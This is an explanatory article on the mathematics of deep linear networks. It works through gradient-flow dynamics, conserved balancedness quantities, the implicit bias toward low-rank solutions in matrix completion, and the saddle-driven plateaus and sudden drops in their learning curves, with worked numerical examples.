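# Deep linear networks: how products of weights learn under gradient flow, and why they favour simple solutions

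## What is a deep linear network, and what is meant by a bias toward simple solutions?

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network without the nonlinear steps. An ordinary network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. A deep linear network keeps only the multiplications. For an input vector x it computes

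y = W_N ··· W_2 W_1 x,

where W_1 acts first and W_N last. The number N of weight matrices is the depth of the network (papers that count layers of neurons instead arrive at N + 1). The single matrix W = W_N ··· W_1 is the product matrix, or effective weight.

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples (x_i, y_i). The usual measure of the mismatch is the squared loss,

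L = ½ Σ_i ‖y_i − W_N ··· W_1 x_i‖².

Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which each factor W_j follows the differential equation dW_j/dt = −∂L/∂W_j.

The weight matrices of a deep linear network multiply together into a single matrix. A shallow network can therefore always compute the same function, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) point out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, the product can be any matrix, so the deep network can compute exactly the same functions as linear regression.

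Writing W as a product of factors does change the shape of the loss. The squared loss is convex as a function of W but not as a function of the factors, and *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a two-line proof. The gradient for each factor contains all the other factors as multipliers, so when every weight is zero, every gradient is zero too. On a convex surface, any point of zero gradient is a global minimum, so the loss cannot be convex in the factors unless the zero map happens to fit the data best.

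### Two weights and one target

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so both matrices are plain numbers, a and b. Let the input be 1 and the target s, a positive number. The network outputs f = ab, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow reads

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

The loss can be plotted as height above the (a, b) plane. It is zero on the hyperbola ab = s, which has one branch through (√s, √s) and a mirror-image branch through (−√s, −√s). Each branch is the floor of a curved valley that extends to infinity at both ends. For s = 1, the floor includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01), and all these pairs of weights compute the same function. The origin lies halfway between the two branches, at height s²/2. The loss is therefore not convex, because along a straight line from one branch to the other through the origin, it rises from zero to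 s²/2 and falls back to zero.

Both derivatives are zero at the origin, but it is not a minimum. Along the line a = b the loss is ½(s − a²)², which falls as a moves away from zero. Along a = −b it is ½(s + a²)², which rises. The origin is therefore a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works this case out in full. Only starting points on the line a = −b lead to the origin, and all others lead to the valley floor.

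Weights near the origin escape slowly, because a product of tiny weights has a tiny gradient. Take s = 1 and a = b = 0.01. The product is 0.0001, so nearly the whole error remains, but each weight moves at a speed of only about 0.01, and the product grows at a rate of (a² + b²)(s − ab), or about 0.0002. A single weight w, starting at 0.0001 with the same target, would move at a speed of about 1, some 5,000 times faster. A third factor slows growth further. With a = b = c = 0.01, the product grows at a rate of about 0.00000003, and the surface at the origin is flat to second order, so even its curvature there does not indicate a way down. Cohen and Razin prove that this second-order flatness appears at the origin whenever N is 3 or more. These slow starts cause the plateaus in the learning curves of deep linear networks.

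### What "simple" can mean for a matrix

With a single target number, every point on the valley floor gives the same f, so training has no choice to make between functions. A choice arises only when W is a matrix and the data leave part of it open. Describing that choice takes a way of breaking a matrix into parts, the singular value decomposition. Every matrix is a sum of modes,

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …,

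where v_i is an input direction, u_i an output direction, and σ_i ≥ 0 the singular value, or mode strength. All the directions have length one. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

The matrix M with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) sends the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the perpendicular input (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 5). M therefore has two modes. The first links the input direction (0.6, 0.8) to the output direction (1, 0) with strength 10, and the second links (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1) with strength 5. Dropping the weaker mode leaves the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), which is the closest approximation to M that a single mode can give.

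Several notions of simplicity come out of this decomposition:

- The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. M has rank 2. A d-by-d′ matrix of rank r takes only r(d + d′ − r) numbers to specify, so a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 takes 975 numbers instead of 10,000.
- The effective rank is a continuous version, useful because trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero. One common definition divides each singular value by their sum, to get shares p_i, and takes exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). For M this gives 1.89. If the weaker mode had strength 0.1 in place of 5, the rank would still be 2 but the effective rank would be 1.06.
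- The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, 15 for M. Unlike the rank it is a convex function of the matrix, which makes it much easier to minimise.

A vector or matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Unlike rank, sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. The identity matrix is sparse but has full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has rank 1 and no zeros. The two properties are related, because a low-rank matrix has a sparse list of singular values. Sparsity is the natural notion of simplicity for diagonal linear networks, whose weight matrices are diagonal, so that each coefficient of the predictor is a product of scalars.

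### Many matrices that fit the same data

Matrix completion is the standard test-bed for these ideas. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix from a few known ones, such as the ratings that some viewers gave to some films. The known entries are the training data and the hidden entries are the test data. Matrix completion is a special case of matrix sensing, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. When there are fewer independent measurements than entries, the problem is underdetermined, meaning that infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly.

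A 2-by-2 case already shows how much hangs on the meaning of "simple". Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second row is (2, ?). Any number in the last place gives zero training loss. Three candidates stand out:

| Hidden entry | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Nuclear norm | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 and 1.56 | 2 | 1.94 | 4.12 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 4 | 10 |
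| 4 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Zero gives the smallest sum of squares, 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, and 4 gives the smallest rank. Which one is correct depends on the true matrix. If it has rank 1, as it would if one viewer rated everything twice as high as the other, then only 4 is correct for the test entry.

If we apply gradient descent directly to W, starting from the zero matrix and training on the three observed entries, the hidden entry stays at 0 because the loss does not depend on it, so its gradient is always zero. If we instead write W = W_2 W_1 and train the two factors, the hidden entry is the second row of W_2 times the second column of W_1. That row also helps produce the observed entry to the left of the hidden one, and that column helps produce the observed entry above it. Fitting the observed entries therefore changes the hidden one as well.

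Implicit bias is the tendency of training to end at some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, even though no term in the loss favours them. Gradient descent on W has an implicit bias toward a small sum of squared entries, and factoring the matrix replaces that bias with another. In the experiments that Cohen and Razin review, deep linear networks trained with small steps from near-zero weights tended to end at product matrices of low rank. A narrow hidden layer would have forced the rank to be low, but the hidden layers in these networks were wide enough to allow any rank.

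An explicit penalty changes the objective. If a small multiple of the nuclear norm is added to the loss, the new minimum in the example lies close to the completion with hidden entry 1, and any competent optimiser will find it from any starting point. There is also theoretical support for using this penalty to look for low-rank matrices. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits is computationally intractable in general, but Cohen and Razin recall a 2010 theorem showing that minimising the nuclear norm finds it, given enough measurements of a suitable kind and a low enough true rank. With an implicit bias, all the completions remain equally good minima of the loss. Which one training reaches depends on the path it takes, and therefore on the depth, the initial weights and the optimiser. The bias is harder to characterise because changing any of these may change the answer.

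### Where the model came from, and why it is still in use

Linear networks entered the theory through a question about optimisation. By the late 1980s, simulations had led several people to believe that gradient descent on neural networks seldom suffers from bad local minima, points where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby but still far from its best value. No analytical result supported this belief until Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved one for linear networks with a single hidden layer. They showed that the squared loss has one minimum, up to changes in the factors that leave the product unchanged. At that minimum, the network computes the ordinary least-squares prediction and keeps only its leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, with one component per hidden unit. Any other selection of components gives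 a saddle. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 3 hidden units, there are 120 possible selections, of which one gives the minimum and the other 119 give saddles.

Baldi and Hornik asserted that the main features hold for several hidden layers, but proved them only for one. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proved that, at any depth, every local minimum is global and every other critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a saddle.

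The matrix M gives an example of this landscape. If M is the map to learn, the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, then the loss is, up to a constant, half the sum of squared differences between W and M. Wendin and Altafini describe the product matrix at a critical point as containing some of the modes of M at full strength and the others not at all. The loss there is half the sum of the squares of the missing strengths, so it has four possible levels: 62.5 with no mode learned, 50 with only the weaker one, 12.5 with only the stronger one, and 0 with both. Every critical point at the first three levels is a saddle.

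This result is strong, but it is limited to the squared loss. For some other losses, a narrow hidden layer can create bad local minima, and so can nonlinear activations. The result also doesn't guarantee that training is fast. In an early conference paper, Baldi warned that the many saddles could trouble gradient descent, and that those with lower loss are harder to leave because fewer directions lead out of them. For an underdetermined problem, the main question is which global minimum training reaches, and the result doesn't answer it. All the completions of the 2-by-2 matrix above are global minima, so knowing that training reaches one does not help to predict the hidden entry.

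Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, followed the path of the weights during training for networks with one hidden layer. He replaced the equations of gradient flow with an approximation that is good when there are many training examples, and solved the result exactly for balanced initial weights (in the two-number example, a² = b²). He focused on networks with more hidden units than the true map requires. In his simulations, averaged over 100 training sets, the error on new data fell until partway through training and then rose. According to his solution, this happens because the parts of the fit that come only from noise are still smaller partway through than they will be at the end. One of the first exact treatments thus already showed a network reaching a simpler map during training and then losing it.

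The main reason to study deep linear networks today is that they share much of the behaviour of real networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count them among the solvable cases from which a theory could be built, as physics was built from the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. The shared behaviours they list are a loss surface dominated by saddles, abrupt transitions during training, oscillations when the steps are large, and solutions that depend strongly on the initial weights. The main alternative, a network linearised in its weights, is just as tractable but does not learn internal features. There are few other options, since explicit solutions exist for only a few of the limiting regimes of large models, as Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) note in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*.

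Wendin and Altafini doubt that the bias toward low rank is a general principle of generalisation because, in their reading, it holds only near the origin of weight space. They also consider it an open question whether any insight into generalisation from linear networks carries over to nonlinear ones.

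## How does the product of the weights move under gradient flow?

Gradient flow acts on the factors W_1, …, W_N, while the network's outputs depend only on their product W. To predict which of the matrices that fit the data training will reach, we need an equation for W itself. Write ℓ(W) for the loss as a function of the product, and G for its gradient ∇ℓ(W), the matrix of partial derivatives of ℓ with respect to the entries of W. The chain rule then gives the motion of each factor:

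dW_j/dt = −(W_N ··· W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1} ··· W_1)ᵀ,

where an empty product counts as the identity matrix. For two scalar factors and the squared loss, this is the pair of equations from the earlier example, da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Multiplying the equation for a by a, and the equation for b by b, makes both right-hand sides equal to ab(s − ab). So a da/dt = b db/dt, and a² − b² stays constant during training. Its initial value determines where a trajectory meets the curve of minima, ab = s. With s = 1, a trajectory that starts at (a, b) = (0.01, 0.01) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79).

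The same trick works for matrices. Multiply the equation for W_{j+1} from the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ, and the equation for W_j from the right by W_jᵀ. The right-hand sides again coincide, which gives

W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ.

If we add the transpose of each side to that side, the left becomes the time derivative of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and the right becomes the time derivative of W_jW_jᵀ. The difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ is therefore constant.

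There is one such matrix for each hidden layer. Its diagonal has an entry for every hidden unit, equal to the sum of the squares of the unit's outgoing weights minus the same sum for its incoming weights. Gradient flow changes both sums by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. The off-diagonal entries give similar constraints on pairs of units. Wendin and Altafini count up to d(d + 1)/2 conserved numbers for a hidden layer of d units, or 5,050 for a layer of 100. The law holds for any loss that depends on the factors only through their product, not just the squared loss, as Menon (2024) stresses in *The geometry of the deep linear network*.

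Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, find it surprising that a gradient flow has so many conservation laws, since one expects them in Hamiltonian systems, the frictionless systems of mechanics. The laws come from a symmetry. Replacing (a, b) by (ca, b/c) leaves the product, and hence the loss, unchanged. For c close to 1, this moves the weights in the direction (a, −b). The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it, which means that a da/dt − b db/dt = 0. For matrices, the corresponding replacement inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a more general law from this kind of invariance and relates it to Noether's theorem, which links the symmetries of a physical system to its conserved quantities.

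Weights are balanced when all the differences are zero. Lindsey and Menon prove that, of all the ways to factor a given full-rank square matrix, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squared weights. On the valley floor for s = 1, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01) have sums of squares of 2, 4.25 and about 10,000, and only (1, 1) is balanced. Gradient flow preserves balance, so a network that starts with the smallest possible sum of squares for its product will also have the smallest possible sum for every later product.

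Random weights are almost never exactly balanced, but if they start small, they are nearly balanced once they have grown. The differences are quadratic in the weights, so starting with weights ten times smaller makes the differences a hundred times smaller, and they stay that small while the weights grow. For example, if a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, one weight is twice the other, but a² − b² is only −0.0003. When the product reaches 1, the weights are about 0.9999 and 1.0001. Cohen and Razin use this argument to justify assuming exact balance for networks that start near zero, as is common in practice. The approximation is poor while the weights are still near their starting size, and it can fail altogether if they start large. The balance is exact if every factor starts as the same multiple of the identity matrix.

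### The equation for the product

By the product rule, the velocity of W is a sum of N terms, one for the motion of each factor:

dW/dt = −Σ_j (W_N ··· W_{j+1})(W_N ··· W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1} ··· W_1)ᵀ(W_{j−1} ··· W_1).

This equation holds for any initialization, but it does not by itself determine the path of W, because the individual factors still appear on the right-hand side. In the scalar case, f = ab moves at speed (a² + b²)(s − f). With s = 2 and f = 1, that speed is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 10,000 for the weights (100, 0.01).

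Balance removes the ambiguity. For scalars, a² = b² implies a² + b² = 2|f|, and so df/dt = 2|f|(s − f). Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, carried this out for matrices of any depth. The matrix W_jW_jᵀ contains the output directions of W_j and the squares of its singular values. W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} contains the input directions of W_{j+1} and the squares of its singular values. If the two matrices are equal, the factors share the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of each layer are the input directions of the next. In the product, the inner directions cancel and the singular values multiply, so a mode of strength σ in W has strength σ^(1/N) in every factor. The partial products then reduce to fractional powers of WWᵀ and WᵀW, and the result is

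dW/dt = −Σ_{j=1}^{N} (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) G (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N).

A fractional power of WWᵀ or WᵀW keeps the matrix's eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power, and the zeroth power is the identity. For N = 1, the equation is ordinary gradient flow on W. For N = 2, it is dW/dt = −G(WᵀW)^(1/2) − (WWᵀ)^(1/2)G.

This equation depends on the network's depth but not on the widths of its hidden layers. A narrow layer matters only because it limits the rank of W. Arora and colleagues tested the equation on a regression task with a single output, for which one hidden unit per layer is enough. They trained networks of depth 2 and 3 by gradient descent from small random weights. They also trained a single-layer model whose updates followed a discrete version of the equation. Its loss curves closely matched those of the deeper networks, and hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar results.

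To see what the equation does to a gradient, split G into components along the matrices u_r v_qᵀ, each of which pairs an output direction of W with an input direction. The equation multiplies the component for r and q by

Σ_j σ_r^(2(j−1)/N) σ_q^(2(N−j)/N).

Rescaling the gradient before each step is called preconditioning. At depth 2, the multiplier is σ_r + σ_q. If W has two modes, of strengths 1 and 0.01, the multiplier is 2 for the strong mode, 0.02 for the weak one, and 1.01 for components that pair a direction of one mode with a direction of the other. The flow thus favours directions in which W has already grown. Arora and colleagues compare this to momentum, a technique in which each step includes part of the previous steps. The comparison relies on W starting near zero, because otherwise its current position is not the sum of its movements so far.

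If two directions both have strength zero, the multiplier is also zero, and the gradient has no effect on that component. Balanced flow therefore cannot change the rank of W. Menon describes the balanced weights as divided into separate surfaces, one for each rank, and the flow never leaves the surface where it started. For example, a 100-by-100 product matrix that starts with full rank still has rank 100 after any finite training time. So when training from a small full-rank start "finds" a low-rank matrix, the effective rank falls, but the exact rank can drop only in the limit of infinite time.

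### Strong modes grow faster

The equation for W also gives the speed of each mode strength. Since the singular vectors have length one, their own changes are perpendicular to them, which leaves dσ_r/dt = u_rᵀ (dW/dt) v_r. Each of the N terms in the equation then contributes the same power of σ_r. In this way Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, obtained the law

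dσ_r/dt = N σ_r^(2−2/N) · (−u_rᵀ G v_r).

The last factor is the pull of the gradient on the mode, that is, the rate at which the loss would fall if σ_r alone increased. The pull depends on the data and on the current W. Given W, depth enters only through N σ_r^(2−2/N). Suppose that two modes, of strengths 1 and 0.01, feel the same pull of 1:

| Depth N | Speed at strength 1 | Speed at strength 0.01 | Ratio |
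|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0065 | 464 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 3,981 |

The factor N speeds up all modes equally, so the gap between their speeds comes entirely from the power of σ_r. The exponent is 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2 and 4/3 at depth 3, and it approaches 2 as depth increases. Adding a second matrix therefore raises the exponent as much as all further layers combined. Because the exponent stays below 2, the ratio in this example cannot exceed 10,000.

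These are speeds at one moment, and the gap between modes builds up over time. Arora, Hu and colleagues worked out the simplest case, a square matrix for which the data give only one weighted sum of the entries. The gradient is then always a multiple of one fixed matrix, so the pulls on the modes stay in fixed proportion once the singular vectors have stopped turning. Suppose two modes both start at 0.01 and the pull on one is twice the pull on the other. By the time the favoured mode reaches 1, the other has reached 0.505 at depth 1, 0.1 at depth 2 and about 0.045 at depth 3. At depth 3, the other mode stays below 0.08 however large the favoured mode becomes. Starting both modes closer to zero lowers this ceiling in proportion.

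The law does not shrink a mode just because it is weak. A mode in W shrinks only when the data pull against it, and it then shrinks more slowly as it gets weaker and never reaches zero in finite time. The modes that are strongest early on may not stay strongest, because a weak mode can catch up if its pull is much larger or if the pull on the strong mode vanishes once the network fits that part of the data.

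### How the modes turn

The directions u_r and v_r move as well. What turns them is the part of the gradient that pairs a direction of one mode with a direction of another. Write g_rq for u_rᵀ G v_q. For a square matrix, the formula of Arora, Hu and colleagues has the output direction u_q turning toward u_r at the rate

(σ_q g_rq + σ_r g_qr) / (σ_r^(2/N) − σ_q^(2/N)),

where a negative value means turning away. The input directions follow a similar formula. If all the mixed terms g_rq are zero, nothing turns. If they are not, modes of similar strength turn fastest, because the denominator is small. Take depth 2 and mixed terms of size 1. Modes of strength 1 and 0.01 turn at about 1 radian per unit of time, while modes of strength 1 and 0.9 turn at 19.

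At depth 2, scaling all the strengths down by a common factor doesn't change how fast the directions turn, so the directions can settle while the modes are still tiny. At greater depth, weak modes also turn slowly.

Earlier work had shown that the singular vectors of W stay fixed if they line up with those of the gradient G. Arora, Hu and colleagues proved the converse for depth 2 or more, assuming that the initial singular values are distinct and nonzero. If the singular vectors stay fixed, only the singular values change, so dW/dt has no mixed components. The preconditioner multiplies each mixed component g_rq of G by a positive number, so every g_rq must be zero. The singular vectors of W are therefore also singular vectors of G.

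For a squared loss with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, G is proportional to W − M, where M is the map to learn. If the directions have stopped turning, they must then be singular directions of M. After a suitable choice of time unit, each strength follows an equation of its own,

dσ_r/dt = N σ_r^(2−2/N) (s_r − σ_r),

where s_r is the strength of the corresponding mode in M. The matrix problem has become a set of separate scalar problems. However, the theorem describes what must be true when the directions stop, and gives no guarantee that they stop early. The support for early alignment is empirical. In matrix completion runs at depth 2, Arora, Hu and colleagues found that the mixed terms stayed small compared with the unmixed ones for as long as the weights were moving.

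### Why no penalty on W produces the same motion

One might hope to copy these dynamics in a single-layer model by adding a suitable penalty to its loss. In 2018, Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved that this is impossible for networks with one output and a depth of at least 3, provided that the gradient of the loss is continuous near W = 0 and not zero there. With one output, W is a row vector, and its equation becomes

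dW/dt = −‖W‖^(2−2/N) (G + (N − 1) P G),

where P G is the part of G that points along W. If the expression after the minus sign were the gradient of some function, its integral around any closed loop would be zero, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as much as they have descended.

The proof constructs a loop that violates this rule. The loop follows a straight line toward the origin in the direction of the gradient there, passes around the origin on a small half-circle, continues straight to the same distance on the other side, and returns on a large half-circle. On the straight stretches, W is parallel to the path, so the projection term multiplies the contribution by N. On the half-circles, W is perpendicular to the path, so the projection term contributes nothing. For depth 3, with a constant gradient of size 1, a large half-circle of radius 1 and a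 small half-circle whose radius shrinks to zero, the straight stretches contribute about 2.57 and the return contributes −2. The total is about 0.57, but the rule requires zero. At depth 2 the contributions are 2 and −2, which cancel, so the theorem needs extra assumptions there. The gradient of a real loss is not constant, but if the loop is close enough to the origin, the gradient varies too little to change the result.

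The theorem does not rule out describing the motion as steepest descent with a different measure of step length. The direction of steepest descent depends on this measure, and the usual one treats all directions in the space of matrices alike. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, showed that balanced flow is steepest descent on the original loss under a Riemannian metric that varies with W. In this metric, the same change in W counts as a shorter step along strong modes than along weak ones. Depth therefore changes the geometry of the descent but not the loss as a function of W. The theorem also does not rule out that the path could end at the matrix with the smallest value of some norm, because the impossibility proof concerns the whole path of W.

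### When depth speeds up training

Arora, Cohen and Hazan also concluded from their equation that extra linear layers can make optimisation faster, even though they add no expressive power. This claim means little for gradient flow, because changing the unit of time changes every speed. It becomes meaningful for gradient descent with finite steps, where overly large steps make training diverge.

Their example is a regression with two weights and two data points, one for each weight, with targets y_1 = 100 and y_2 = 1. The loss is the sum of the fourth powers of the errors, divided by 4. The large first error limits the step size to less than 2/y_1², or 0.0002. At that step size, plain gradient descent takes about 7,500 steps to halve the second error. In a network of depth 2, the equation multiplies the gradient by the length of the weight vector, which is about 100 once the first weight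 has reached its target. The steps can therefore start small and grow later, when larger steps are safe. The squared loss gives no such benefit, because its safe step size does not depend on the error.

For a special case of this problem, Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived a speed-up of at least y_1/(4ε), where ε is the initial size of the first weight. This can be enormous, but it assumes that the initial weights are in roughly the same ratio as the targets, and that the step size is chosen so that the first weight lands on its target in one step. These assumptions are favourable, so the bound shows that large gains are possible but gives little information about typical gains.

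Their 2018 experiments gave mixed results. On a regression task with 2,565 examples of gas-sensor readings, they tuned the step size separately for each model. Networks of depth 2 and 3 trained slightly slower than a single layer with the squared loss, but much faster with the fourth-power loss. Gradient descent at depth 3 was also faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two methods that adapt the step size for each weight, on the single-layer model. It was considerably slower than Adam, a third such method, although adding depth made Adam faster as well. In a nonlinear network for recognising handwritten digits, replacing each matrix in the fully connected layers with a product of two matrices added about 15% to the number of parameters and made the training loss fall considerably faster. Cohen and Razin cite several later applications of this replacement in nonlinear networks.

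More recent theory limits the gain from depth in two-layer linear networks. According to *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025), the network's convergence rate near a global minimum differs from the single-layer model's by at most one factor of a condition number. A condition number measures how unevenly a linear map stretches different directions. The benefit of depth therefore depends on the loss, the optimiser and the stage of training.

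Whether depth speeds up training also depends on the initialization. In the gas-sensor task with the fourth-power loss, a network of depth 4 that started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and one of depth 8 was still stuck after 100,000. The preconditioner that speeds up learning when the weights are large had shrunk the gradient to almost nothing because the weights were small. When Arora, Cohen and Hazan started each factor near the identity matrix instead, both networks improved immediately and trained faster than the single layer.

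## Why does learning stall on plateaus and then drop suddenly?

The stuck networks in the gas-sensor experiment started near the saddle at the origin. We can calculate how long a network stays there and how abruptly it leaves by solving the separate equation that each mode follows once the directions have stopped turning. Saxe and colleagues did this in 2013, and later work on staged learning builds on their solution.

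### The S-shaped curve of a single mode

Saxe and colleagues took a network with one hidden layer and whitened its inputs, that is, they transformed them linearly so that they became uncorrelated with equal variance. Let the map to learn have modes of strength s_1, s_2, and so on. For mode r, write a_r for the vector of weights from its input direction to the hidden units, and b_r for the vector of weights from the hidden units to its output direction. The strength of the mode in the product matrix is the dot product a_r·b_r. Gradient flow gives

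da_r/dt = (s_r − a_r·b_r) b_r − Σ_{q≠r} (a_r·b_q) b_q,

and the same equation with a and b exchanged. The first term makes a_r and b_r grow and turn toward each other until their dot product reaches s_r. The sum pushes a_r away from the b-vectors of the other modes, so the modes compete for directions among the hidden units.

This competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start. Saxe and colleagues therefore chose initial weights for which a_r and b_r point the same way and are perpendicular to the vectors of every other mode. The competition terms are then zero and remain zero. If a_r and b_r also have the same length, the strength u = a_r·b_r obeys

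du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that grow toward a fixed capacity. Its solution from a starting strength u_0 is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u_0).

While u is much smaller than s, it grows exponentially, as u_0 e^(2st), but from such a small base that the loss hardly changes. The growth becomes visible when u is a noticeable fraction of s, and it levels off as u approaches s. The mode reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/u_0 − 1)/(2s). The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2/s, whatever the value of u_0. A smaller u_0 therefore lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise, which makes the drop in loss look more sudden. Both times are proportional to 1/s, apart from the logarithm in the first, so the network learns strong modes first.

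If a map has modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.25, and each starts at u_0 = 0.001, they reach half strength at times 1.04, 3.45 and 11.0. The loss, half the sum of the squared gaps, starts at about 8.5. It falls to about 0.53 after the network learns the first mode, 0.03 after the second, and 0 after the third. The steps are somewhat rounded. At time 1.5, the three strengths are 3.90, 0.02 and 0.002, and the loss is 0.52, close to the ideal plateau. The weakest mode takes almost 9 units of time to climb, and its step would be too small to see on an ordinary plot.

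The loss of a single-layer model trained on the same whitened data decays smoothly from the start, without plateaus. Its modes follow du/dt = s − u, so they all reach half their final strength at time 0.69. The order in which the two-layer network learns its modes therefore comes entirely from the factorisation.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on a task with 32 items, each with 1,000 output features. They generated the features by a random process that ran down a five-level binary tree, so items on neighbouring branches had similar features. The networks had 32 hidden units and started from small random weights instead of aligned ones. In the linear network, the mode strengths rose along curves close to the predicted ones, but somewhat late because of competition between the modes. A network with tanh units, whose response flattens for large inputs, behaved similarly. They called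 the formula a reasonable approximation in both cases, but warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### Why deeper networks can wait much longer

At depth N, the equation for a separate mode is, as before, du/dt = N u^(2−2/N)(s − u). At depth 3, it is easier to follow the common size w of the three weights, with u = w³. They obey dw/dt = w²(s − w³), and integrating gives

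t = (1/s) [1/w_0 − 1/w + ∫ x/(s − x³) dx],

where the integral runs from w_0 to w. With u_0 = 0.001, each weight starts at 0.1, so 1/w_0 is 10, while the other two terms together amount to less than 1.5 at half strength. The wait is therefore roughly 1/(s w_0). The table gives the exact times to half strength, along with those for a start a thousand times smaller:

| Mode strength | N = 2, u_0 = 0.001 | N = 2, u_0 = 0.000001 | N = 3, u_0 = 0.001 | N = 3, u_0 = 0.000001 |
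|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 2.37 | 24.9 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 9.14 | 99.1 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 24.9 | 34.5 | 395 |

The smaller start roughly doubles the waits at depth 2 but makes them about 11 times longer at depth 3. The climb hardly changes. For the mode of strength 1, it takes 2.2 units of time at depth 2 and 2.0 at depth 3. With the smaller start, the wait before this climb at depth 3 is about 98 units.

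At depth 2, the wait grows like log(1/u_0). At any greater depth N, it is roughly 1/((N − 2) s w_0^(N−2)), which grows like (1/u_0)^(1 − 2/N). The scaling differs because a tiny mode's relative growth rate is constant at depth 2, but at greater depth it is lower for smaller modes.

The same difference means that deeper networks separate similar modes more easily. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that a depth-2 model needs an exponentially small initialization to learn its modes one after another, while a polynomially small one is enough for deeper models. Suppose two modes have strengths 1 and 0.9, and we want the weaker one to still be below 0.01 when the stronger one is halfway learned. At depth 2, the equations above require u_0 to be about 10^(−20), or initial weights of 10^(−10). At depth 3, u_0 can be about 0.00002, or initial weights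 of 0.026. A depth-2 network therefore learns modes in clearly separate stages only if their strengths are well separated or its initial weights are extremely small.

How much depth lengthens the wait depends on what stays fixed as layers are added. If every weight starts at 0.1, a depth-10 product starts at 10^(−10), and the formula gives a wait of about 12 million for a mode of strength 1. If the product starts at 0.001 instead, each of the ten weights is about 0.5 and the wait is about 31. Saxe and colleagues kept the starting product fixed when they trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started every mode at 0.001 and tuned the step size separately for each depth. The number of steps needed levelled off as the depth grew, as their theory predicts. In the theory, a very deep network takes only a finite number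 of extra steps, though that number grows in proportion to 1/u_0.

Layers that start small cause the delay, so a network escapes the plateau sooner if only some of its layers start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that if r layers start at size ε and the rest at size one, the length of the first plateau doesn't depend on ε when r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows like ε^(−(r−2)) when r > 2. The total depth affects only the constants. The proof also covers networks with smooth nonlinear units, as long as the target has some linear correlation with the inputs.

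### Plateaus as visits to saddles

During each plateau in the example, the weights are near a critical point. At a critical point, each of the three modes is either learned or not, so there are eight kinds. Training comes close to four of them, where the network has learned none of the modes, the strongest one, the two strongest, or all three. The first three are saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2, and the last is the global minimum.

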